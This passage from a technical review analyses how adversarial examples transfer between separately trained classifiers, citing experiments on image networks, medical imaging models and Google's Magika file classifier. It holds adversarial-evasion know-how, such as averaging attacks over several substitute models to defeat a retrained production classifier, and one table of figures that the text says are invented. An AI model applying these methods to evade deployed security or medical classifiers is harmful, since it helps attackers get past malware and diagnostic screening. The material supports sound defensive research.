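| Architecture | SGD to SGD | Adam to Adam | SGD to Adam | Adam to SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 89.9% | 98.2% | 91.6% | 95.3% |
| VGG11 | 58.6% | 51.8% | 77.5% | 64.5% |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation | 83.0% | 49.1% | 62.1% | 50.4% |

Training with Adam instead of SGD made ResNet18 copies more alike and VGG11 copies less alike, and Ravikumar and colleagues declined to recommend either optimizer. BenShmuel found that Adam's large first steps align two networks early in training, which would explain the ResNet18 result but not the VGG11 one. Oddly, adversarial examples from an SGD-trained copy of plain VGG11 transferred better to Adam-trained copies than to other SGD-trained ones.

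Adam may not be the only difference between the columns. Ravikumar and colleagues mention weight decay and momentum only for the SGD networks, and weight decay shrinks the leftover random weights that Melamed and colleagues identified as one source of weaknesses that copies don't share. It is safer to read the columns as a comparison of two training recipes.

PGD also worked poorly on some of the networks trained with Adam. On VGG11 it fooled the source network on about 3,290 images, while another attack fooled the same network on nearly 8,280. The 51.8% therefore describes only the minority of images on which PGD worked, and it may not hold for the rest.

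### Attacks that stop at the boundary

The lowest rates in the first table come from attacks that look for the smallest change. The attack of Carlini and Wagner is useful here because a single setting, $\kappa$, controls how far it goes past the decision boundary. If $Z_i(x')$ is the score the network gives to label $i$ before it converts scores to probabilities, the attack looks for the smallest perturbation for which

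$$\max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x') - Z_y(x') \ge \kappa$$

With $\kappa = 0$ it stops at the boundary. With $\kappa = 30$ the wrong label must lead by 30 points.

Ravikumar and colleagues ran both versions on the same SGD-trained ResNet18 copies, so any weaknesses the copies share were the same in both experiments. With $\kappa = 0$, the average perturbation had a Euclidean length of 0.18 and 3.9% of examples transferred. With $\kappa = 30$, the length was 0.99 and 82.9% transferred. DeepFool, another minimum-distortion attack, had a transfer rate of 5.5%. Many of the low-confidence examples may fail to transfer because they stop short of the other copy's decision boundary, though Ravikumar and colleagues describe them as tailored to a specific network.

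The same setting distorts the comparison between optimizers. With $\kappa = 30$, only 25.1% of examples transferred between ResNet18 copies trained with Adam, compared with 82.9% for SGD. But the perturbations on the Adam networks were only 0.27 long. The scores of these networks evidently change more over a given distance, so the attack reaches a lead of 30 points sooner and stops. PGD, whose perturbations had nearly the same length on both kinds of network (1.41 and 1.43), gave the opposite ranking. Ravikumar and colleagues also report that examples made on SGD-trained networks transfer well to Adam-trained ones but not the reverse. For ResNet18 this holds for the Carlini-Wagner attack (88.3% against 14.9%) but not for PGD (91.6% against 95.3%), so the asymmetry probably reflects the length of the perturbations.

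### Whether one substitute predicts the outcome for another

An attacker can't tell from an average transfer rate whether a particular example will work on a particular target. Katzir and Elovici argued that knowing this matters more than the average, since an attacker who must not be caught can't accept even a 20% chance of failure. In their setup, the attacker knows the target's architecture, training set and training algorithm, and lacks only the weights.

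The first experiment used a convolutional network trained on MNIST and 100 different adversarial examples made from each of 1,000 test images. The examples came from a white-box variant of HopSkipJump, an attack that moves along the decision boundary and leaves its examples very close to it. All 100,000 were then tested on 100 copies of the network trained with different seeds. On average, an example fooled 8% of the copies, and 2% of the copies gave it the same wrong label as the source network. In a second experiment, with VGG19 networks on CIFAR-10 and 100 examples from each of 100 images, these figures were 36% and 23%.

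Transfer depended mostly on the starting image. On MNIST, the standard deviation of the transfer rate among the 100 perturbations of one image averaged 0.02, compared with 0.18 across all examples. Most images yielded examples that fooled few copies or none, and a handful yielded examples that fooled most copies. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviations were 0.19 and 0.45, so the particular perturbation mattered more there.

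The third experiment tested how much the source's seed matters. Katzir and Elovici trained two source copies, attacked the same images on each with identical settings, and tried both sets of examples on the same 100 targets. The two sources gave the same outcome in 80% of cases, and in 82% when only the same wrong label counted as a transfer. Much of that agreement comes from cases where neither example fooled the target. When Katzir and Elovici excluded examples that never transferred, agreement dropped to 27% and 14%. They concluded that an attacker cannot practically predict whether a given example will transfer.

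The two sets of figures together say more than either does alone. Suppose that the exclusion removes each case in which neither example fooled the target. (This reading makes a figure as low as 27% plausible, because two unrelated outcomes with equal odds would agree at least half the time.) Then 27% agreement implies the following split of all the cases:

| Outcome on a target | Share of cases |
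|---|---|
| Neither example fooled it | 73% |
| Both examples fooled it | 7% |
| Exactly one fooled it | 20% |

On these figures, each source fooled a target 17% of the time on average. When one source's example succeeded, the matching example from the other source also succeeded 43% of the time, two and a half times the average. If success also requires the same wrong label, the average falls to 12% and the conditional rate to 25%. So seeing an example fool one copy gives an attacker useful but far from certain evidence about the next copy.

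That supports Katzir and Elovici's narrower claim, about attackers who need a guarantee of success. It gives weaker support to their broader claim that transfer poses little threat to real systems, since many attackers can tolerate failed attempts. Their attack also leaves examples close to the decision boundary, where transfer is least reliable. Two PGD sources on the same networks might well agree much more often.

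### Attacks averaged over several copies

An attacker who can train one substitute can usually train several and look for a perturbation that fools all of them. Averaging over the substitutes keeps the part of a perturbation that copies share. Nakkiran did the opposite, using ten copies to remove that part.

Gubri (2023), in *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples*, gives this a probabilistic form. The attacker doesn't know the target's weights $w$, so the weights are a random variable, with a distribution that depends on the training data and procedure. The best perturbation is the one that raises the loss most on average over that distribution. Independently trained copies are samples from it, so an attacker with $K$ copies can approximate the average:

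$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[J(w, x+\delta, y)\big] \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(w_k, x+\delta, y)$$

The linear model of shared and private gradients, in which $q$ is the squared length of the shared part, shows what to expect. Averaging $K$ gradients leaves the shared part intact and shrinks the squared length of the private remainder to $(1-q)/K$. A perturbation of length $\eta$ along the average changes a new copy's output by

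$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{q + (1-q)/K}}\;\eta$$

A white-box attack on that copy would change its output by $\eta$, so the fraction is the share of this change that the attacker gets without seeing the target.

| Copies averaged | Effect if $q = 0.5$ | Effect if $q = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 58% | 26% |
| 10 | 67% | 38% |
| No limit | 71% | 45% |

Averaging helps most when copies share little, and the first few extra copies bring most of the gain. Even with many copies, an averaged perturbation has less effect than a white-box perturbation of the same length, because the part specific to the target stays unknown. A longer perturbation can make up the difference. If $q = 0.2$, it must be five times as long as the white-box perturbation with one substitute, and 2.2 times as long with many. A transfer rate counts only whether the output crossed a boundary, so a modest increase in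 effect can produce a large increase in the rate.

Ravikumar and colleagues found that one network's gradient is often much larger than the others', so a plain average of the gradients follows that network alone, especially when the perturbation budget is small. They took the sign of each network's gradient before averaging, which gives every network equal weight on each pixel. In direct attacks on groups of networks, this was up to 1.56 times as successful as the usual method.

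Training many networks also takes a lot of computation. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) replaces the independently trained copies with sets of weights sampled during training. Its method, cSGLD, adds noise to the training steps and raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles, so that one run passes through several good sets of weights. On ImageNet the attack reached a 94% success rate, and training took 2.4 exaflops of computation, compared with 11.6 for an ensemble of independently trained networks. Across ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method raised the success rates of four attacks by up to 83.2 percentage points, both between networks of the same architecture and between different ones.

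A second method from Gubri's thesis, called LGV, starts from one trained network, continues training for a few passes at a high, constant learning rate, and collects the weights along the way, without looking for separate solutions. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) classes both methods with the ensemble attacks, which began in 2017 with groups of networks of different architectures. Gubri reports that LGV alone outperformed four established techniques, and combinations of them, by 1.8 to 59.9 points.

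LGV works surprisingly well given that the networks it collects are near neighbours rather than independent copies. One explanation is that many private weaknesses depend on the exact weights and vanish when the weights move a little, so even neighbouring networks don't share them. Gubri's third result is consistent with this. He trained a single source network to keep its loss low when its weights change, and it beat an ordinary source, even one stopped at the best moment in training, by up to 47 points. Sharpness-aware minimisation aims for the same property, and the networks trained with it in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* also produced a smaller share of private adversarial examples.

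### A deployed classifier

Nasr and colleagues measured the effect of reseeding on a production classifier, Google's Magika, which assigns each file to one of 113 types. Gmail used it to route attachments to specialised malware scanners. Google had published the weights, so an attacker could run a white-box attack on the classifier Gmail used. The simplest defence is to leave the published version available and secretly deploy a retrained one, which turns the attack into a transfer attack between copies.

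Nasr and colleagues tested this on 1,130 files, ten of each type. With one substitute model, the attack succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% for the white-box attack at the same budget. The substitutes differed from the target in their initial weights and the order of their training data. The researchers also trained them on their own collection of 20 million files, which came from a similar distribution to Google's, so the different data, as well as the seed, may have lowered the success rate.

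Retraining with a new seed stopped more than half of the attacks, but attackers could easily get around this by using more than one substitute model. Adding a second substitute made a clear difference, and with more of them the success rate approached the white-box rate. Adversarial examples made on substitutes with a different architecture from the target transferred less well than those made on reseeded copies, but attackers could compensate by training a varied group of substitutes.

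Nasr and colleagues concluded that no standard way of making the deployed version differ from the public one would stop an attacker with enough computing power. Google instead deployed a version that first transforms its input using a secret key. An attacker with 512 substitutes and five times the budget of the reseeding experiment succeeded against it only about 20% of the time.

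## How much transfer is lost when the training data are disjoint

Two copies trained on the same images have fitted the same individual examples, including odd and mislabelled ones, and some of their common weaknesses might come from those examples. Training the copies on disjoint subsets removes that possibility. Any transfer that remains must come from the architecture, the training procedure, or patterns that both subsets contain because they were drawn from the same source.

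### Two halves of MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves, A and B. They trained one fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units on A and another with the same architecture on B. They trained a third fully connected network, with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units, on A. Each network perfectly classified the half it was trained on, and misclassified about 2% of the test images and 2.3–2.5% of the other half.

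They made minimum-distortion examples from test images on each network and tested them on the other two. They then scaled up each perturbation from a root mean square of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1 and repeated the test. The table shows the share of examples that the target misclassified, including the roughly 2% it would have got wrong without any perturbation.

| Source | Target | Differs, besides the seed | Minimum distortion | Distortion of 0.1 |
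|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100, half A | 100-100, half B | Training half | 5.9% | 43% |
| 100-100, half B | 100-100, half A | Training half | 8.2% | 27% |
| 100-100, half A | 123-456, half A | Widths | 26.2% | 98% |
| 123-456, half A | 100-100, half A | Widths | 6.25% | 96% |
| 123-456, half A | 100-100, half B | Both | 5.1% | 22% |
| 100-100, half B | 123-456, half A | Both | 8.2% | 50% |
| Gaussian noise of the same size | All three networks | | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

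At minimum distortion, the two copies misclassified only a few percentage points more of each other's adversarial examples than of noisy images. That alone doesn't show that the training sample affects transfer, because transfer between two networks trained on the same half was no higher in one direction (6.25%). The small rates are also imprecise. Every minimum-distortion rate is a multiple of 1/256, to within rounding, which suggests that each pair was tested on about 256 images and that the standard error is about 1.5 points.

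The larger distortion is more informative but no longer tiny. Its Euclidean length is 2.8, about the distance between the closest 4 and 9 that Goodfellow found in MNIST. Examples made on the wider network fooled the 100-100 network trained on the same half of the data 96% of the time, and the one trained on the other half 22% of the time. Both targets have the same layout and started from weights unrelated to the source's, so most of the 74-point gap is probably due to the difference in training data.

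The study measures this loss less directly for copies. No two of its networks share both a layout and a training half, so no pair differs by seed alone, and the drop to 43% or 27% between the copies could in principle come from the seed. But changing both the seed and the widths lowered transfer by only two to four points, which suggests that changing the seed alone would have had little effect. Each figure also comes from a single training run. Neither half is special, so the copies' two rates should be about equal. The 16-point gap between them is too large to come from testing on only 256 images, so individual runs evidently vary a lot.

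### Separating the sample from the seed

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, treated the loss as linear near the image, and found that the success of a transferred attack then depends on how steep the target's loss is and how well the two networks' gradients align. For a perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ along the source's gradient,

$$\text{increase in the target's loss} \approx \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|\,\cos\varphi$$

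where $\nabla_x \ell$ is the gradient of the target's loss and $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. To see what a change of sample does to the angle, take the model of shared and private gradients and split each copy's gradient into three parts instead of two:

$$g = c + a + b$$

Here $c$ is the same in every run on data from this source, $a$ depends on the training sample, and $b$ depends on the seed. If different samples give unrelated $a$ and different seeds give unrelated $b$, then $\cos\varphi$ is $\|c\|^2+\|a\|^2$ for two copies trained on the same sample and $\|c\|^2$ for two copies trained on disjoint samples. If the squared lengths of $c$, $a$ and $b$ were 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, a transferred perturbation would have 60% of the white-box effect with the same sample and 40% with disjoint samples.

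An experiment on copies with disjoint data measures $c$ but can't show whether the missing part is $a$ or $b$. Seed-only experiments, such as those in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, measure $c$ and $a$ together. Isolating the effect of the training sample requires both kinds of experiment, with training sets of the same size, and a random-noise control.

Suppose a researcher randomly splits 50,000 training images into halves A and B and trains the source network on A. The researcher trains one copy on A and another on B, each with a new seed, and tests the source's PGD examples on both. As a check, the researcher also trains a pair of copies on all 50,000 images. The results in this table are invented.

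| Source trained on | Target trained on | Seed | Transfer rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A and B | New | 90% |
| A | A | New | 80% |
| A | B | New | 60% |
| Random noise of the same size | B | | 3% |

The attack fools the source on every image that the rate counts, so the rate starts at 100%. It fell by 20 points when the target was trained on the same half of the data with a new seed, and by another 20 when the target was trained on the other half. Above the noise floor, transfer was 77 points between copies trained on the same half and 57 between copies trained on different halves, so 74% of it survived the change of sample. Comparing copies trained on all the images with copies trained on different halves would overstate the effect of the sample, because 10 of the 30 points lost came from training on fewer images.

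The size of the gap also depends on the perturbation budget. If doubling the budget raised the same-half and other-half rates to 99% and 97%, training on different data would seem to reduce transfer very little, even though the networks were the same. With a minimum-distortion attack, both rates might be near 6%, again with no visible gap. The comparison is useful only at a budget where the same-half rate is well above the noise and well below 100%, and it needs several random splits because results vary between runs.

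### Learning methods with little or no randomness

Some classifiers have no seed to speak of, and for them disjoint data alone isolate the sample. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, split the 50,000 MNIST images that they used for training into five disjoint subsets of 10,000. On each subset they trained five kinds of model:

- a convolutional neural network
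- logistic regression
- a linear support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples
- a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the commonest label among the training images most like it

For each of the 25 models, they made 10,000 adversarial examples from the test images. They tuned the attacks until each model misclassified nearly all of the examples made against it, then tested those examples on the four other models of the same kind.

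Between logistic regressions, more than 94% of the examples transferred in every pairing, and between neural networks at least 49% did. Fewer examples transferred within each of the remaining three kinds of model. Papernot and colleagues suggested that wide margins protect support vector machines, and that the other two kinds may be harder to fool because an attacker can't compute gradients for them.

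The seed hardly affects logistic regression, so the few points of transfer it lost came almost entirely from the difference in training data. That loss is small for subsets of only 10,000 images, which agrees with the linear explanation of transfer. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no training run, so all of its loss came from the difference in data. No two of the neural networks were trained on the same subset, so the effects of data and seed on their transfer can't be separated.

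The transfer rates for different kinds of model aren't directly comparable, because the attacks differed. The neural networks and logistic regressions were attacked using FGSM with a budget of 0.3, three times the per-pixel size of the stretched perturbations in the MNIST-halves experiment. Papernot and colleagues reported no noise control, but Szegedy and colleagues had tested Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 on models trained on the full MNIST set. The noise caused errors on 4–5% of images for networks with two hidden layers and on 16% for a lightly regularised linear classifier. Both measured transfer rates are far above these error rates.

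Demontis and colleagues explain why a complex model might lose more transfer than a simple one. A model has high variance if the function it learns changes a lot when the training sample changes. Logistic regression can fit the data in only a few ways, so two samples give similar boundaries. A flexible network can fit individual examples closely, so an attack that maximizes its loss may stop at a local maximum that is absent when the same network is trained on other data. Their experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces supported this account. Simpler models, whose loss varies less, typically made better substitutes. High variance would also explain the large drop in transfer in the MNIST-halves experiment, where the networks fitted their 30,000 training images with no errors.

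### Medical images

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, come closest to the full design. They trained Inception-v3 and Densenet-121 networks from random weights to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, classify chest X-rays, and find metastatic cancer in patches of lymph-node tissue. They divided each development set into two equal halves, keeping all of a patient's images in the same half. Each half held about 39,000 retinal photographs, 43,000 X-rays or 147,000 tissue patches. They trained the target on one half, one source copy on the same half, another on the other half, and a third on only half of the other half.

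To make noise, they randomly shuffled the pixels of each adversarial perturbation, which keeps its size exactly but destroys its pattern. The perturbation budget was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255.

The measure of damage is the AUC, which for a yes-or-no diagnosis is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and below 0.5 the network usually gives the healthy image the higher score. The figures are averages over FGSM and PGD and over both architectures.

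| Source of the perturbation | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Shuffled perturbation | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Copy trained on the same half | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Copy trained on the other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Copy trained on half of the other half | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Other architecture, same half | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Other architecture, other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

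Attacks made on a copy trained on the same half of the data as the target lowered the target's AUC for the retina by 0.42. Attacks made on a copy trained on the other half lowered it by 0.30, or 71% as much. The figure was 70% for chest X-rays and 43% for lymph nodes. The shuffled perturbations had almost no effect, so the attacks worked because of their pattern. These percentages are only a rough guide to how much transfer survived, because AUC isn't a transfer rate and doesn't fall in proportion to the number of images that change label.

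The lymph-node result is surprising because that task had the most images. One possible reason is that the 147,000 images are patches from a smaller number of microscope slides. Patches from the same slide are alike, so the full set may contain much less information than 147,000 independent images would.

Halving the source's training set reduced the fall in AUC from 0.30 to 0.11 for the retina but made little difference for lymph nodes. Accidental correlations are one likely cause. In a random sample of $n$ images, a pattern unrelated to the label will still have a correlation with it of about $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.005 for 39,000 images and 0.016 for 3,900. A network that uses many such patterns acquires weaknesses that a copy trained on other images won't have. The part $a$ should then shrink as the training set grows, so results on small subsets probably overstate how much the sample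 matters for networks trained on millions of images.

For the retina task, changing the architecture reduced transfer about as much as changing the data, and for the other two tasks it reduced transfer more. Once the architecture differed, also changing the data made little difference except on the retina task.

### Shared pretraining

Many medical systems are trained on ImageNet first and then on medical images. Two such networks of the same architecture start the medical training from identical weights, so they aren't independent copies, and they share the ImageNet data even if their medical data are disjoint.

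Bortsova and colleagues compared pretrained pairs with randomly initialised pairs that learned from the same half of the medical data. For the retina, the attack between pretrained networks of the same architecture lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.00, so the target ranked every diseased image below every healthy one. Between randomly initialised networks, the AUC after the attack was 0.44. Pretraining also increased transfer for chest X-rays (AUC after the attack 0.31 with pretraining, 0.48 without) but reduced it for lymph nodes (0.61 with, 0.41 without). The gain in clean AUC from pretraining followed the same order, at 0.08 for the retina, 0.03 for X-rays and zero for lymph nodes.

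In another experiment, the targets were trained on a tenth of one half of the data (roughly 3,900 retinal photographs) and the sources on all of the other half (39,000), with no patient in common. Pretrained retina networks fell from 0.88 to 0.13 under attack. Randomly initialised ones fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but they had barely learned the task, so they had little performance to lose. The X-ray networks had learned a little more, and the attack again transferred better between pretrained networks (0.69 to 0.58) than between randomly initialised ones (0.64 to 0.63).

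Pretraining on ImageNet also increased transfer between Inception-v3 and Densenet-121, which can't start from the same weights. For the retina, the AUC after an attack across architectures was 0.24 with pretraining and 0.55 without. Some of the shared weakness must therefore come from what both networks learned on ImageNet, though identical starting weights might explain part of the effect when the architectures match.

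Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of medical systems use private data, because attacks transfer less well when the attacker has to train a substitute on other data. But their results show that starting both networks from the same pretrained weights can restore most of the lost transfer, so the effect of disjoint training data also depends on whether the networks share pretraining.

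### Training data from another source

An attacker who collects images independently will usually have a different source as well as a different sample. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) tested this case. For each of three tasks (bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women), the researchers collected one set of images through Google and another through Bing, removed duplicates within each set, and checked the pictures by hand. They kept 10,000 images per set and trained AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11 networks on each at four levels of class balance, for 72 networks in all. They ran seven attacks between every pair of networks for the same task.

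Alecci and colleagues found that attacks did much better when source and target had the same architecture, whether or not the two had learned from the same search engine's images. TI-FGSM, an attack designed for transfer, came close to a 100% success rate in four of the eight combinations of matched and mismatched conditions on the men-or-women task. Between different architectures, most attacks had little success. This suggests that a modest change in where the training images come from reduces transfer less than a change of architecture does. However, the study allowed perturbations of up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, with only a loose limit on how different the picture could look, and large perturbations hide differences between networks.

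Their direct analysis of the data source is weaker. They compared attacks from Bing-trained networks on Google-trained ones with attacks in the opposite direction, found that the success rates had different distributions, and concluded that collecting one's own data might reduce transfer. But both directions involve mismatched sources, so the comparison shows an effect of direction without testing whether the mismatch matters. They also report a statistically significant difference for cats and dogs, where they describe the two distributions as almost overlapping, but not for men and women, where they saw a partial mismatch.

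The testbed also has no pair of networks that differ only in seed. When source and target matched in data, architecture and balance, they were the same trained network, so switching the search engine changes the seed as well as the data. The 72 networks allow a better comparison. Two networks with the same architecture but different class balance, both trained on Google images, come from separate runs on largely the same photographs. Comparing their transfer rates with those between a Google network and a Bing network that also differ in balance would show the effect of changing the search engine. Alecci and colleagues reported both cases but did not compare them in this way.

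Several studies have also reported poor transfer in image forensics, where networks detect whether a picture has been manipulated. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics* (Barni, Kallas and colleagues, 2018) included cases in which the attacker's and the analyst's networks differed only in their training dataset. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) pushed each example further past the source network's decision boundary, until the wrong label led by a chosen margin. Success rates then exceeded 80% in most cases, across mismatches of architecture and of training data. The altered images kept a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, which means that the root-mean-square change in pixel values was less than about 8 brightness levels out of 255. Like the stretched MNIST perturbations, this shows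 that part of the apparent loss comes from attacks that stop too early.

Recent studies don't isolate the effect of disjoint data either. The attack by Nasr and colleagues on Google's file classifier changed both the data and the seed. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) applied the scheme of Alecci and colleagues to networks that detect faked faces. The success rate of PGD dropped from 99.6% on one dataset to 65.1% in the "cross-dataset" case, but all the detectors were trained on the first dataset and only the attacked images came from the second. In the 65.1% case, the source and the target were the same trained detector, so the drop doesn't measure transfer between copies.

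### What disjoint subsets still have in common

Two random halves of a dataset share its peculiarities. If most of the cats in the dataset were photographed indoors, most of the cats in each half will be too. The halves also share the same cameras, cropping, class definitions and labelling habits. A high transfer rate between copies trained on such halves therefore shows that the shared weakness doesn't depend on particular examples, but not what would happen to a copy trained on images from another distribution.

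Bortsova and colleagues took the medical images for each task from a single public dataset, so their comparison measures how much transfer an attacker loses by training on different patients from the same dataset. An attacker whose images come from another hospital, with different scanners and a different mix of patients, might lose much more. The comparison between Google and Bing images uses two sources, but both search engines index the same web, and the same researchers chose and checked the pictures. Removing duplicates within each set also doesn't prevent the same photograph from appearing in both.

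The data view and the learning view both predict high transfer between networks trained on disjoint halves of the data, so finding it doesn't favour one view over the other. The data view predicts it because both halves contain the same faint patterns. For the learning view, the theorem of Frei and colleagues implies it for clustered data.

Low transfer is also ambiguous, because the weaknesses could come from the seed or from accidents of each network's own sample. Nakkiran's black and white images with randomly wrong labels are an extreme case of the second explanation. Two copies trained on disjoint sets of them would have to fit different wrong labels in different places, and would probably share few weaknesses. On real data, the loss of transfer due to the sample should shrink as the subsets grow, but the loss due to the seed need not, so repeating the experiment at several subset sizes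 would help separate the two.

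## Whether copies fail in the same direction and with the same wrong answer

A high transfer rate, such as 95%, may mean that the copies have nearly the same weakness, or that their gradients overlap only a little and the perturbation was large. In the model of shared and private gradients, $q$ is the cosine of the angle between the two copies' gradients, and a perturbation must be four times as long to have the same effect at $q = 0.2$ as at $q = 0.8$. A random-noise control doesn't separate the two cases, because noise has almost no overlap with either gradient. Better tests compare the directions that fool each network, the distance to each network's decision boundary, or the wrong labels that the networks give.

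### Counting adversarial directions

Tramèr and colleagues asked how many perturbations at right angles to one another fool a network on the same image, and how many of those also fool a second network. Their method treats the loss as linear near the image, so a perturbation $r$ raises the loss by $r^\top g$, where $g$ is the gradient. Suppose that misclassification requires the loss to rise by $\gamma$ and that the perturbation can have a Euclidean length of at most $\epsilon$. A direction then works only if its cosine with the gradient is at least

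$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon\,\|g\|_2}$$

The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\alpha^2$ of them can work. An attacker can reach this maximum by choosing directions that all lie at the same angle to the gradient. With $d$ pixels, the number is

$$k = \min\big(\lfloor 1/\alpha^2 \rfloor,\; d\big)$$

Tramèr and colleagues tried several values of $\gamma$ for each image and kept the one that gave the most successful directions. These are their average counts for MNIST with a budget of 5:

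| Source and target | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Random mixtures that fool the source | Random mixtures that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Two convolutional networks | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions comes from the fully connected pair. The networks in that pair differ in depth, and those in the other pair differ in their layers, so neither pair consists of copies. The counts show that networks with different layouts can share many directions, but they don't cover two networks with the same layout.

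The number of directions also depends heavily on the budget. If the budget is five times the smallest perturbation that works, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and there are 25 directions. Halving the budget leaves six. Two linear classifiers with identical weights have only one weakness, the direction of their weights, but at the larger budget they would share all 25 directions. These are therefore better seen as 25 ways of tilting one perturbation away from the gradient while still crossing the boundary than as 25 separate flaws.

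This also explains why the mixtures transferred more often than the individual directions, only 56% of which transferred between the fully connected networks. With 44 directions, each lies about 81° from the gradient and may only just fool the source network. Mixing them cancels much of the movement perpendicular to the gradient, so a mixture points closer to the gradient.

### How far apart the boundaries are

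A more direct test measures how far an image must move before each network changes its answer. For a network $f$, an image $x$ and a direction $u$ of length 1, Tramèr and colleagues defined the minimum distance as the smallest movement that changes the label:

$$D_u(f,x) = \min\{\epsilon > 0 : f(x+\epsilon u) \ne f(x)\}$$

The distance between the boundaries of two networks along that direction is then $|D_u(f_1,x) - D_u(f_2,x)|$. They used three directions for each test image. The adversarial direction points to an adversarial example made on the source, the legitimate direction to the nearest test image of another class, and the random direction to a random point that the source puts in another class.

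The closest result for copies comes from comparing two undefended, fully connected networks of the same design on MNIST. The networks must have been trained separately, because identical networks would have identical boundaries. Along the adversarial direction, the source network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and the two networks' boundaries were 0.32 apart. A perturbation of about 1.96 would therefore be enough to fool both networks on a typical image, and the attack allowed perturbations of up to 5.

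These two numbers help to separate the explanations. The gap between the boundaries is only a fifth of the distance to the first one, so the copies share most of the weakness in this direction. If the second boundary were always the farther one, and the networks differed only in the direction of their gradients, a ratio of 1.64 to 1.96 would correspond to $q \approx 0.84$. A budget of 5 would fool a copy with much less overlap, down to $q \approx 0.33$. The transfer rate at that budget therefore says little about how similar the networks are. (Mądry and colleagues compared the gradients of separately trained networks directly.)

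A minimum-distortion example, which stops just past the source's boundary at 1.64, could fall 0.32 short of the copy's.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that the boundaries of different kinds of model were close in harmless directions. For logistic regression on MNIST, the boundary was about 4 from the image in the legitimate direction, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 away from it. Accuracy alone explains some of this closeness, because if two networks both correctly classify an image and its nearest neighbour from another class, both boundaries must lie between the two images. Random directions don't have this constraint, but most pairs of models still had boundaries closer to each other than to the image in those directions. The main exception was a support vector machine used as the source, whose adversarial directions gave much larger gaps. Transfer between copies may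 therefore not require a special shared flaw, because networks that have learned similar functions will also be weak in similar places.

### The same mistake, a different mistake or none

If two copies respond to the same pattern in a perturbation, they should also give the same wrong label. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) named this the "same mistake effect" and reported it for networks choosing among 1,000 labels. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues studied it for copies in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021). For each image counted in the conditional transfer rate, the target can give the correct label (unfooled), the source's wrong label (same mistake) or another wrong label (different mistake).

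For each architecture, the researchers trained two networks from the same initial weights and a third from different ones. The first two differ only in the order of the training data and, where the network uses dropout, in which units were dropped. They also used earlier checkpoints of the source network as targets. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (larger photographs), each with ten classes.

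Most of the examples that fooled the target caused the same mistake in both copies, compared with the 11% expected by chance, which is good evidence of a shared cause. The rate of shared mistakes and the rate of all mistakes had a correlation above 0.99, but this is less impressive than it looks because shared mistakes make up most of the total.

Two networks can also make the same mistake because some classes look alike. Cats look like dogs, so two networks may both label a perturbed cat image "dog" without having any adversarial pattern in common. Waseda and colleagues found signs of this in a dataset of 100 aircraft types. When an untargeted attack made the source and target networks predict different wrong types, the two types tended to come from the same manufacturer.

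An attack towards a randomly chosen class is a cleaner test, because natural similarity is unlikely to make both networks choose that class. When examples made this way on ResNet-18 from the aircraft images fooled VGG-16, a network of another design, VGG-16 gave the same wrong label as ResNet-18 in only 6.0% to 9.8% of cases, though this is well above the 1% expected by chance. Nakkiran's PGD examples are stronger evidence that copies give the same wrong answer, because more than half of them made a new copy give the chosen label.

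Even very similar networks sometimes made different mistakes on the same adversarial examples. With a one-step attack towards a random class on STL-10, a copy with the same initial weights as the source network gave a different wrong label to about 20% of the examples that fooled the source. With larger perturbations, the copy made the same mistake as the source on more of the examples that had not fooled it before, but the share of different mistakes stayed about the same or grew. That share should have fallen if different mistakes came only from perturbations that were too small. The copies evidently respond somewhat differently to the same perturbation, whatever its size.

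Waseda and colleagues also tried two minimum-distortion attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, on CIFAR-10. The resulting examples rarely transferred, even to the source network's own checkpoint from epoch 80 of 100, so a low transfer rate with these attacks is not evidence that two networks are very different.

### One perturbation, two chosen wrong answers

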